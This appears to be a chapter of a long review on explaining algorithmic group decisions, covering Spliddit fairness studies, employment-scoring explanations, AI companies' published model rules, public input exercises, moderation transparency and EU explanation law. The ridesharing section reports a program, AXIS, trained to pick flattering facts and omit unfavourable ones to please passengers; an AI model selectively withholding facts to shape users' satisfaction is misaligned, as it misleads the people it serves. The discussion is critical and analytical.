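*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) studies Spliddit, a public website that divides things among people. Each person privately rates how much they like or dislike each item, and an algorithm from economics computes a division that meets a mathematical definition of fairness.

In one experiment, 103 people in groups of two to five had to prepare a kitchen for an imaginary party by doing real chores, such as washing dishes, mopping and sorting rubbish. Sixteen groups let Spliddit's algorithm divide the work, and 17 divided it themselves in a discussion of up to ten minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of their own share at 4.8 if the algorithm had decided and 6.0 if the group had. For the whole division, the ratings were about 4 and 6. They gave much the same ratings after doing the chores.

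When people divide work through discussion, they learn the reasons for the division as they make it. They hear who hates mopping and see who volunteers. One participant who got the harder work still called it fair because they had volunteered for it. The experiment therefore can't show how much an explanation from Spliddit could have narrowed the difference.

People who saw themselves as influential in groups thought discussion produced a much fairer division than the algorithm did, while people with little influence saw less difference. In an earlier study by Lee and Baykal, a quarter of the 55 people who used Spliddit said it helped with awkward situations, such as having to say that someone had done less than the others. Member 4 might also prefer rating the rooms in private to arguing about them with four people who have other priorities.

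### Seeing what the others received

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, added explanations to Spliddit. In 23 groups of two to seven, 71 people divided snacks and drinks that they then kept. Each person spread 1,000 points over the items to show what they wanted. They rated the fairness of the result three times:

1. After seeing who got what.
2. After an explanation. A diagram showed step by step how the algorithm worked and what it guaranteed. A table then showed the points that everyone had given each item, who got it, and how many points' worth each person had received.
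3. After a chance to change the division on screen, first alone and then in a discussion with the group.

The next table separates people who began with a rating of 6 or 7 from those who began with 5 or lower. The rows for everyone combine the two groups, weighted by size.

| | At first | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, satisfied at first (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
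| Own share, less satisfied at first (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Own share, everyone | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's division, satisfied at first (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's division, less satisfied at first (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Group's division, everyone | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

After the explanation, people who had been satisfied gave lower ratings and people who hadn't gave higher ones. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one when asked again. The averages across everyone avoid this problem, and they barely changed. In that respect, the results are consistent with those of the questionnaires about invented groups, which showed no reliable effect of explanations on perceived fairness.

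The interviews, however, show that people had reasons for changing their minds. Sixteen were reassured to see that each person had received items worth a similar number of points to that person. One woman had wondered whether she got more items because of her sex, until the table showed that the other person had wanted only certain things.

Thirty people objected to uneven totals. Fifteen of them had received their first choice and assumed the others had too. One participant called the division fair between two members but unfair to another, whose total was about a third of theirs. An explanation can therefore make a decision seem less fair to winners as well as losers, by showing them that someone did badly.

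Lee and colleagues describe a similar result from René Kizilcec's study of peer grading. Explaining how an algorithm adjusted the grades increased students' trust, but showing the original grades and the adjustments as well lowered trust among students who hadn't got the grade they expected.

The co-op would face the same effect. From the totals alone, member 3 would learn only that the workshop won by 30 to 27. A table of all the ratings would also show that two people rated the workshop 2. Member 3 would then understand the decision better but might think it less fair.

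The explanation also led twelve participants to blame an unsatisfactory result on the people who had entered the points rather than on the algorithm. They were partly right, since the points did affect the result. But somebody also chose the algorithm, and a table of inputs and outputs draws attention away from that choice. Member 4 could likewise be told that the system only added up what the members gave it.

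Lee and colleagues warn that designers who know openness can make a decision seem less fair may respond by treating the people who lose out better or by showing them less. Research on shared rides has found that showing people less can work well.

### Choosing the facts that please

In *Explaining Ridesharing*, Zar, Hazon and Azaria (2021) asked which facts an app should tell passengers to make them happier with a shared ride. They took up a research agenda that Hazon and Azaria had co-written with Kraus and others.

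In theory, an app that may keep quiet but may not lie gains nothing by withholding information. Suppose a private taxi would have cost between $10 and $20, with every price equally likely, and the app wants the passenger to think it would have been expensive. If the passenger takes silence to mean the average price, $15, the app will reveal any price above that. Silence then means a price below $15, or $12.50 on average, so the app will also reveal anything above $12.50. This continues until silence suggests $10, and the app might as well always reveal the price.

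*Information Disclosure for Increasing User Satisfaction From a Shared Ride* (2023) finds that the result still holds if the app gains nothing by lying. If the app is only penalized for lying, it may sometimes keep quiet, or it may lie.

Zar and colleagues asked 523 people to play the role of a ridesharing company and choose the facts most likely to please a passenger. They used the second round of these choices, from 180 people, to train a program called AXIS, which selects facts for new rides. Another 430 people, rating imagined rides, were more satisfied when AXIS had chosen the facts than when they read the full information or randomly chosen facts.

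In one example, a shared ride took 13 minutes and cost $7.53. The full version gave the price and time of the alternatives: $13.83 and 12 minutes for a private taxi, and $2.50 and 26 minutes for public transport. AXIS told the passenger that the ride had saved $6.30 over a taxi, that a taxi would have cost 83% more, and that the ride had saved time over public transport. It left out that public transport was $5 cheaper and that a taxi was a minute faster. (The example also puts the time saved at 4 minutes, although the full version's figures give 13.)

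These experiments show that people can be happier with the same outcome when they don't hear what they missed. But nobody in them took a ride, and the facts never concerned the other passengers, so we can't tell whether Bob would mind less about Alice getting out first if he knew about her class.

### Adding the power to change the result

In the snack study, ratings rose most at the last stage, when people could change the division. Ratings from people who had been unhappy with their own share rose from 4.04 to 5.22. Only 5 of the 23 groups changed anything, so most of the improvement came without a change to the division.

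Part of the reason is that people tried other divisions and found each one made somebody worse off. Seventeen said this helped them accept the result. In the discussion, members also explained their numbers. When one member said she wanted a particular snack for a flight, another thought she should have it. Many participants spoke up for whoever had the lowest total.

Lee and colleagues' design can't show how much of this was due to people's power to change the result. The stage where they could change it always came last, after the explanation, and included a discussion, which Lee and Baykal had already found that people like. A cleaner test would let some groups discuss the result without being able to change it, and let others change it without getting an explanation.

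*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations improved people's opinion of how well the decision-maker had informed them, while a way to contest the decision improved their opinion of the procedure. Both opinions contributed to how fair the decision seemed overall, and neither strengthened the effect of the other. The study found no evidence that human oversight helped. If this holds for groups, a better explanation won't make up for having no way to contest the decision.

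Numbers can also make it harder to object. In one of the snack groups, a member wanted to give their only item to someone who valued it more and was willing to take it. A third member pointed out how far the giver's total would fall. The receiver became uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Seven other participants found it hard to say they were dissatisfied because, judging by their points, they should have been satisfied. If the co-op had chosen the reading room, the others could have told member 4 that a 7 is a good result, even though member 4 would still have had nowhere to pray.

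Trying alternatives also won't always make people accept the decision. If member 4 clicked on the reading room, the total would fall by only 3 points, and nobody would be left with a use they rated 2. Member 4 would come away with a better argument against the workshop. Giving people better arguments is a good reason to offer the tool, but a company that offers it to calm people down may be disappointed.

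### Leaving the understanding to others

When a group receives an explanation, its members may not all read it. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people without technical training whether Austria's public employment agency should use a program that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The program was real, but the agency put it on hold in 2021 over privacy objections and never used it on live cases. Twelve people worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. Some participants were job-seekers or job counsellors, whom such a program would affect directly.

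The explanation consisted of 36 cards, each with a question and a short answer. The cards covered the program's data, its calculations, how counsellors would use it, and why the agency wanted it. Participants began with four basic cards and could ask for more detailed ones. They then answered four questions about an invented job-seeker named Harald, such as whether he could appeal, and decided whether the agency should use the program.

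People working alone answered about three of the four questions correctly on average, and people in groups about two. Several individuals calculated Harald's exact score, but every group guessed. This doesn't prove that groups understand less, because 11 of the 12 individuals had been to university, compared with about half of the people in groups.

The groups' conversations show how one person can end up being the only one who understands. In one group, a member thanked a colleague for solving what they called a maths problem. This division of labour is sensible if the colleague is right and the others can follow the answer, but it often failed in the two groups of job-seekers. One participant said they were "too stupid" for the task, and another said that everything had already been said. People generally became more confident in their decisions, except in these two groups. The job-seekers,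 whom the program would have scored, therefore gained least from the cards.

A co-op that posts one explanation in a shared channel could have the same problem. If one member replies "makes sense", the others may stop reading. Asking each member separately to predict a result, as in the tests of understanding, would show whether they had understood the explanation. People who worked alone missed hearing other points of view, so it is probably best for members to read the explanation alone first and then discuss it.

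### Disagreeing about what is fair

Most of these decisions involved conflicts of interest, in which everyone agreed that snacks were good and mopping was unpleasant but disagreed about who should get what. Some disputes were about principle, though. Spliddit's algorithm for goods looks for the division with the largest product of everyone's point totals. It would choose totals of 500, 500 and 300 over 400, 400 and 400, because the products are 75 million and 64 million. One participant thought it should do more to narrow the gap between people's totals. He had not objected to the algorithm's description, and noticed his disagreement only when he saw what it did.

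Eight people in the study found that their idea of fairness differed from the one built into the algorithm. The explanation worked for them, because they understood the rule well enough to reject it. A questionnaire that covered only fairness would have counted this as a failure.

People's prior views of fairness can also affect how they respond to different styles of explanation, as Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) found in *Explaining Models*, a study of explanations of a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. A sentence or two may do little to change such views. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), telling participants that hiring is unjust to marginalised groups slightly lowered their rating of hiring procedures and left their other fairness ratings unchanged. On average, they already considered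 hiring unfair.

It helps to ask people separately whether a system follows its rule and whether the rule is right. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025), two robots assigned cookie-decorating tasks to pairs of people. The researchers told participants that one robot considered only how fast each person worked, while the other also considered their preferences, then asked which robot had done better on the factors it was designed to consider.

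Schmude and colleagues' groups came closer to a conflict of values. In one, a member who had favoured the employment program was shocked to read, on the card about its calculations, that the program rated women lower than men and counted caring duties only against women. Three of the four members changed their private votes from yes to no. The card could persuade them because it revealed a fact that conflicted with a value they already held.

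Another group disagreed about whether a few facts can represent a person. One member thought the program would be more objective than a counsellor, while another denied that such facts were neutral. The members couldn't settle this with the cards and argued mostly from experience. They never reached agreement, and a majority voted against the program.

In a third group, three members who had first voted no later voted yes. One said they had not changed their mind but wanted the group to reach a decision, and another was still leaning towards no. A discussion after the co-op's decision could put similar pressure on member 4, and the group would then appear to agree more than it did. The co-op could reduce this pressure by letting members object in private before the discussion.

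The ability to adjust a result is most useful when there is something to trade. A group can pass a chocolate bar from one member to another. The co-op has only one room, but it can divide the room's hours, for example by closing the workshop at prayer times. "I have nowhere else to pray" may persuade the others much as the flight did, because it gives a practical reason for a number. If member 4 objects instead that worship should never have been scored, closing the workshop for an hour doesn't address this, although member 4 may still welcome it.

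None of these studies asked people to accept a decision that went against a religious or moral duty. The stakes were usually small too, and according to *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), the stakes of a decision strongly influence how fair it seems.

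## Explaining a deployed model to everyone it affects

Member 4 might ask a chatbot whether a shared building should give worship priority over hobbies, and Member 1 might ask it the same question, hoping for the opposite answer. The answer depends largely on a policy the chatbot's company wrote and on how well training made the model follow it, rather than on a sum of the members' ratings. The company has to explain that policy to millions of people who will never meet and who disagree about much more than how to use a room.

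### What changes with the size of the group

Several lessons from small groups still apply. People can understand a rule and still reject it, so the company has to defend its policy as well as state it. Someone has to check whether the model follows the stated policy, and outsiders can do some of this by sending the same request with one detail changed. A public explanation is still easier to believe than private ones, because journalists would soon catch a company that told conservatives its assistant leaned conservative and told progressives it leaned progressive. The restaurant experiments also suggest, though less strongly, that publishing a rule isn't enough to make people think it's fair.

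Other lessons from the co-op don't apply to a deployed model. The co-op could agree on a rule before anyone knew which use it favoured, but most users arrive long after the company has fixed its policy. The company doesn't score the considerations it weighs, so it has no total or margin to report. It can't ask millions of people to criticise a draft, so it has to rely on a sample. Privacy is easier to protect in one respect, since nobody can work out from a policy which individuals wanted it. Counterfactuals are riskier. In the co-op they stir up blame, but telling a user exactly which change would have got a refused request through also shows them how to get round the rule.

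The audience also includes people who never use the system. For example, a chatbot's policy on political persuasion affects voters who read what other people wrote with the chatbot, but those voters aren't part of the conversations where they could ask about the policy.

### Publishing the rules

OpenAI issued a major revision of its rulebook, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the reason is that models now take more consequential actions, so they need to understand people's intentions well enough to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values at the centre of the new version as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also reports that OpenAI writes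 the Spec, sets the outer boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers who build products on a model direct it within those boundaries, and users direct it within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found this ranking of instructions essentially unchanged. Three of its levels show how it works:

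- **Root:** only the Spec itself can set these rules, and no developer or user can change them.
- **User:** the model follows these rules unless the user explicitly overrides them.
- **Guideline:** the model can drop these weak defaults if the context implies that it should.

In October, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and reporting an action's side effects from the root level to the user level. Mowshowitz regretted this, though it may change little in practice. Readers of the Spec can at least look up who has the power to change a given behaviour, information that most group recommenders don't give their members.

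Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the document sets out intentions and reasons at length because the company thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values. The document itself, *Claude's constitution*, states that Claude is its primary audience and that Anthropic aimed for precision over accessibility. A member of the public who reads it to learn why Claude behaves as it does is therefore reading an explanation written mainly for the model.

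Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. People who want an explanation can check the model's behaviour against a rule fairly easily, but the rule may not cover their case. A description of good character covers every case, though careful readers may disagree about what conduct it implies.

Examples could help with both problems, if they are hard enough. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles lead to the same answer, so neither a reader nor a model learns what to do when the principles conflict. Researchers have used problems to test people's grasp of restaurant rules, and OpenAI could do the same for the Spec. It could show people difficult requests, ask what the model should do under the Spec, and see how often those who had read it agreed with the company.

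A rulebook also describes what a company wants from its model, but it doesn't faithfully explain any particular answer. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to report the differences, for example in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. OpenAI has tested how well its models follow the Spec, using prompts that AI systems wrote and experts reviewed, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an article on the February 2025 version. Reports like these let outsiders judge how accurately the rulebook describes the model.

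### One contested question, two sets of reasons

Suppose a user asks whether abortion is wrong. People who agree on every medical fact still disagree about this, so any policy for answering will displease somebody.

OpenAI engages with such questions mainly for the sake of the asker's freedom. According to Maginative, the February 2025 Spec contained the sentence "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* connects the policy with the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Mowshowitz found the October 2026 version similar in philosophy to the previous one, so OpenAI probably kept this reasoning.

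Anthropic asks Claude to be restrained in giving opinions mainly because Claude serves people on all sides of moral and political divides. Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to treat all of them fairly. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinion on the most heated ones. It may politely decline to give one even if the user asks. This restraint applies mainly to questions on which informed people differ because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

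Three people might object to a balanced answer about abortion. One wants the assistant to avoid the subject, and OpenAI's reason directly addresses that objection. Another wants to hear what the assistant "really thinks", and the comparison with a judge explains why it holds back. The third believes that abortion is killing, or that it is a basic right, and thinks that presenting both sides is itself a moral mistake. Neither company's reason answers the third objection, because this person disputes the policy of treating the positions evenly. Member 4 is in much the same position.

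The most a company can honestly offer the third person is probably an appeal to self-interest, since an assistant that took sides might side against them. That is a real reason to accept the assistant's restraint, but it is the kind of reason people have for accepting a truce, and it won't persuade someone who is confident that their own side would win.

People also disagree about which questions are contested. If Claude treats a claim as settled, a user who thinks it is still open will see the plain answer as bias, and Anthropic's distinction between values and evidence gives that user no way to dispute how the question was classified.

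An individual refusal may come with less explanation than the policy. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a passage in which Anthropic lets Claude withhold its reasons for declining a task if that seems prudent, as long as Claude is open about not helping. OpenAI intended the February 2025 Spec to cover every reason for which its models should refuse. So a user may have to look in the rulebook and guess which part applied.

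### Asking the public what the rules should be

A company can answer "who decided this?" more convincingly if the people affected had some part in deciding. The best-known early attempt was Collective Constitutional AI in 2023. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The voters fell into two opinion groups. The researchers selected proposals that had support in both groups, rewrote them as instructions and trained a model on them.

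Anthropic (2023) published the public's principles beside its own constitution, and roughly half of the ideas overlapped. The public's list includes choosing the response that is most accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, the one that is easiest to understand, and the one that is as truthful as possible. The selection method resembles the bridging algorithm behind Community Notes and has the same drawback. It dropped rules that one group loved and the other hated, so the finished list gave little guidance on the questions that had divided people. The only explanation for leaving a rule out was that it did not have support from both groups.

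OpenAI ran an international exercise in 2025, which OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Nobody read the Model Spec itself. The exercise had four steps:

1. Participants saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, each with four possible replies. Three of the replies represented different realistic opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o.
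2. They ranked the four replies and explained their ranking. They also scored the replies against prepared criteria and wrote some criteria of their own.
3. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, read the Spec and ranked the same replies.
4. Researchers examined the disagreements between people and the ranker, and turned some of them into proposals for changing the Spec.

On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

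Average agreement can be high even when agreement on contested questions is poor. If people agreed with the ranker 90% of the time on 70 uncontroversial prompts and 57% of the time on 30 contested ones, the overall figure would still be about 80%. The ranker is also a debatable stand-in for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open, that results depend on which model does the ranking, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

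The company tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model found patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The automated method missed people's wish for an assistant that picks up indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed it, but no researcher could read a million people's reasons.

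OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications and changes of principle. In clarifications, people wanted behaviour that fitted the Spec's principles but its wording was open to interpretation, while in changes of principle they wanted behaviour that did not fit those principles. OpenAI warned that it would be less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the hierarchy. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. The reviewers considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

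Those reasons are better than a bare refusal because people who disagree can examine them. A participant who ranks a persuasive political message first is judging one message to one reader. The company also has to consider what happens when anyone can request a million such messages, which the participant had no chance to weigh. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged the replies in isolation and that more deliberation should come before any more significant changes.

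The participants had no criticism round like the one that improved the Habermas Machine's statements. OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, and it accepts that outsiders may not see a process with many automated parts as legitimate. It published the data, so others can look for views its method missed.

The company presented the October 2026 revision mainly as part of its own work on aligning models with human values. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues for going further and having ordinary citizens deliberate over the principles. This would more fully answer the question of who decided, though the citizens would still have to explain their choices to the people they outvoted.

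### Telling people why a post disappeared

Online communities have long had to explain disputed rules to large memberships. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where each community has volunteer moderators. When moderators explained why they had removed a post, its writer was less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people.

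The researchers could not assign explanations at random, and the size of the data set doesn't make up for that. Moderators who explain their decisions may also write clearer rules, and they may make more effort with people who seem willing to learn.

In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it happened. Those who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

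These results seem to favor explanations more than the restaurant experiments did. One plausible reason is that the Reddit users had lost something and often could not see why, while the people judging restaurants had lost nothing and could see every rating. But a survey of volunteers is only weak support for this.

Other studies concern explanations that the whole community can read. In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms in 2,190 Online Science Discussions* (2019), Matias reported an experiment in a Reddit science community with 13 million subscribers. In discussions randomly chosen to begin with an announcement of the rules, newcomers were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow the rules, and their participation rose by 70% on average. In *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2024), Jhaver, Rathi and Saha found that users who had seen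 explanations of why other people's posts were removed went on to post more than similar users who had not.

None of this shows that people came to agree with the rules. Someone may follow a rule because they find it reasonable, because they have learned which posts get removed, or because they are tired of losing posts. Moderators who want agreement have to argue for the rule itself. The moderators of AskHistorians, a Reddit community that deletes answers without enough depth, have published a series of posts called "Rules Roundtable". Each post explains the reasoning behind a rule, and members can comment on it. A company could do the same for the most disputed parts of its model's policy, although a public thread with millions of readers would need heavy moderation.

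European law now combines private and public explanation of content moderation. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires a platform to give users a specific statement of reasons when it restricts their content, and users can contest the decision. Online platforms above a certain size must also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database, where researchers can look for patterns across millions of decisions.

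### Whether explanation is owed to the person or the community

The loan applicant from the bank example wants reasons because the decision was about her. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the rest of her community is owed reasons too, and in fact comes first. His argument runs as follows:

1. Computational systems give some people power over others, meaning the ability to shape their prospects, options and beliefs without being open to the same in return. When the powerful use these systems to settle and enforce an institution's norms, they govern.
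2. Such power threatens individual freedom, equality and a community's ability to direct its own affairs, even if it does good. So the powerful need more than good results. They must also use power in the right way (procedural legitimacy) and have the right to use it (proper authority).
3. Governing power meets these two standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether it does. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
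4. Members can find this out only if the powerful are able to explain their decisions. The duty to explain is therefore owed to the community that authorises the power, and not just to the people whom a decision concerns.

The argument depends most on the third step, which Lazar defends with an imagined town. The residents want 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. You can't check the claim, so the order gives you no reason to obey. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

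He concludes that the powerful don't have to explain every decision, but they must be able to when called upon. He also thinks an explanation of the whole decision system may do as well as explanations of single decisions, especially where each decision is minor but the total effect is large, as on social media. In his view, the public needs to know which rules the operators applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike, how small a change would have reversed the result, and which people were responsible at each stage. It doesn't need to understand how a neural network calculates.

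The Model Spec and Claude's constitution partly meet these standards. Lazar called Anthropic's publication of an earlier constitution a step forward, but added that the way Claude applied it remained opaque. He thought OpenAI's GPT-4 was worse, since a refusal might come from a separate content filter, the model's original training or later adjustments. Both companies have published much more since he wrote, but the question of authority remains. OpenAI states that it writes the Spec, so the public knows who decides, but this does not show that the company has a right to decide for everyone.

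Lazar doubts that users' agreement to a company's terms is enough, because one person's agreement affects people who never agreed, and because opting out of digital services altogether is too burdensome to be a reasonable alternative. Consent is perhaps a stronger defence for chatbots than for the platforms he had in mind, since a user who dislikes one company's policy can try another's, but it doesn't cover the voters who read messages that other people generate.

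Lazar also responds to the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation, since most patients would choose a mysterious drug over a well-understood one that works less well. He replies that trials can measure whether a drug works, and that doctors and patients want the same thing, but often neither is true when an algorithm helps to govern people. If a court detains someone because a program predicts another crime, nobody can learn whether the prediction was right. His reply would be even stronger for disputes about values, where people disagree about what a good result would be.

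A harder objection is that a full explanation of a search ranking would help people game it. Lazar allows operators to explain themselves to the community's representatives in confidence, as an army might to a parliamentary committee. This protects the system, but the people who lose out get no explanation themselves.

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) offers the best reply in defence of an individual right. Vredenburgh bases the right on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules that govern them, adapt their behaviour to those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. In Washington, D.C., the school system used a secret scoring model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the scores. Even if a committee had examined the model in private and found no problems, the teachers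 would still have been unable to challenge a score or improve it.

Lazar grants that an illegitimate decision may wrong the person it concerns, though he says that person will often have no valid complaint if the result was substantively justified. But Vredenburgh's argument suggests that the person cannot know whether the result was justified until somebody gives them the reasons. She describes Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-paid jobs and learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. He had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and they could not have judged from a score alone whether the result was justified.

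She also answers the worry about cost. In her view, organisations owe people a high-level description of the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, and general information about what tends to produce a good result, but they need not write each person an individual account. Independent experts should also be available to help for free. This is close to what Lazar wants for the community, and he calls her argument complementary to his.

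Lazar and Vredenburgh both discuss the Australian scandal known as Robodebt. From 2016, the government sent debt notices to people on benefits, using a program that spread their yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a casual worker earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The program would assume she earned $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights and bill her for benefits she had rightly claimed when she had no work. Lazar holds that an explanation showed the public that the government was applying a rule it had no right to apply, while Vredenburgh holds that knowing the general method lets a person see why her own notice is wrong.

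The case suggests that each kind of explanation depends on the other. One recipient might think a false debt is a clerical error, and many people have to compare notices to see that a rule is producing these debts. They can do that only if each of them has received a notice.

Some philosophers doubt that individuals need a right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg, in *No right to an explanation*, accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare to support a right. But people who never receive an explanation seldom discover that they needed one, so the known cases are probably an undercount. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. That works best where everyone agrees which outcomes are good, and member 4 and the co-op disagree about this.

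Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, criticises counterfactual explanations in particular. An algorithm might tell parents what they must do to keep their child, such as move house or seek mental health treatment. This gives the parents a way to reach their goal, but they have to take the advice on trust, and the state gains power over their private lives. The explanation also places the responsibility on them and takes the system's own terms for granted. Pamuk prefers a justification of the whole system, in language the public can understand and by standards set through politics. Her objection is serious for the bank's advice to the loan applicant, but weaker against Vredenburgh, who wants people to receive the rules and the reasons for them, which they can dispute.

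### What the law gives to one person and to a group

The law imposes both kinds of duty. For individuals in the EU, the older source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains how its parts fit together. Under Article 15, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects and, where the law permits them, gives the person a right to human intervention and to contest the result. The GDPR explicitly mentions obtaining an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation.

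Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter on February 27, 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula alone would not be enough, but an account of how different data would have changed the result might be, though Pamuk distrusts counterfactuals of this kind.

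Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives affected people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that people who want to contest a decision need to know its rationale as well as how the system works.

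The duties to groups come mostly from labour law, where workers already have representatives who can receive an explanation on their behalf. The table lists these duties alongside the individual rights.

| Law | Who can use it | What they receive | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects | Information about the logic, human review and a chance to contest | Applies |
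| AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the decision's main elements | Tied to high-risk rules that the EU has postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Workers' representatives and the workers affected | Notice before an employer uses a high-risk system at work | Postponed to December 2, 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) | People working through digital platforms, and their representatives | Explanations of individual decisions, and information about the systems | National laws were due by December 2, 2026 |
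| Spain's 2021 rule | Works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff | The parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions or jobs | Applies |

The postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classing them do not yet apply. One could argue that Article 86 itself has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the main high-risk duties. A person who wants reasons this month would still do better to rely on the GDPR.

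The group rights differ greatly in what an employer must explain. Article 26(7) will require an employer only to announce that it will use a system. Representatives can then ask questions, but the article doesn't entitle them to answers about how the system treats people. The Spanish rule requires the company to disclose the system's rules, so a works council could learn, for example, that a shift-allocation program favours staff who accept late changes. The council could then object on behalf of parents and carers, who might not have noticed the pattern in their own shifts.

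However, a representative has to decide whose objection to press. If the same program pleases students and harms parents, the works council has the same problem as the co-op, and must explain its position to members who wanted the opposite. An individual right protects a worker whose council has sided with the majority.

The Platform Work Directive provides for both. A courier can demand an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and the platform must give written reasons for serious measures such as closing an account. The couriers' representatives receive fuller information about the systems and can call in an expert of their choice. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay the expert's reasonable costs, an arrangement similar to the free experts Vredenburgh proposed.

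None of these rights would normally help someone who objects to a chatbot's answer about abortion or worship, because the answer is not a decision about that person in the legal sense and chatbot users have no works council. For now, users depend on what the company chooses to publish and whom it chooses to consult.
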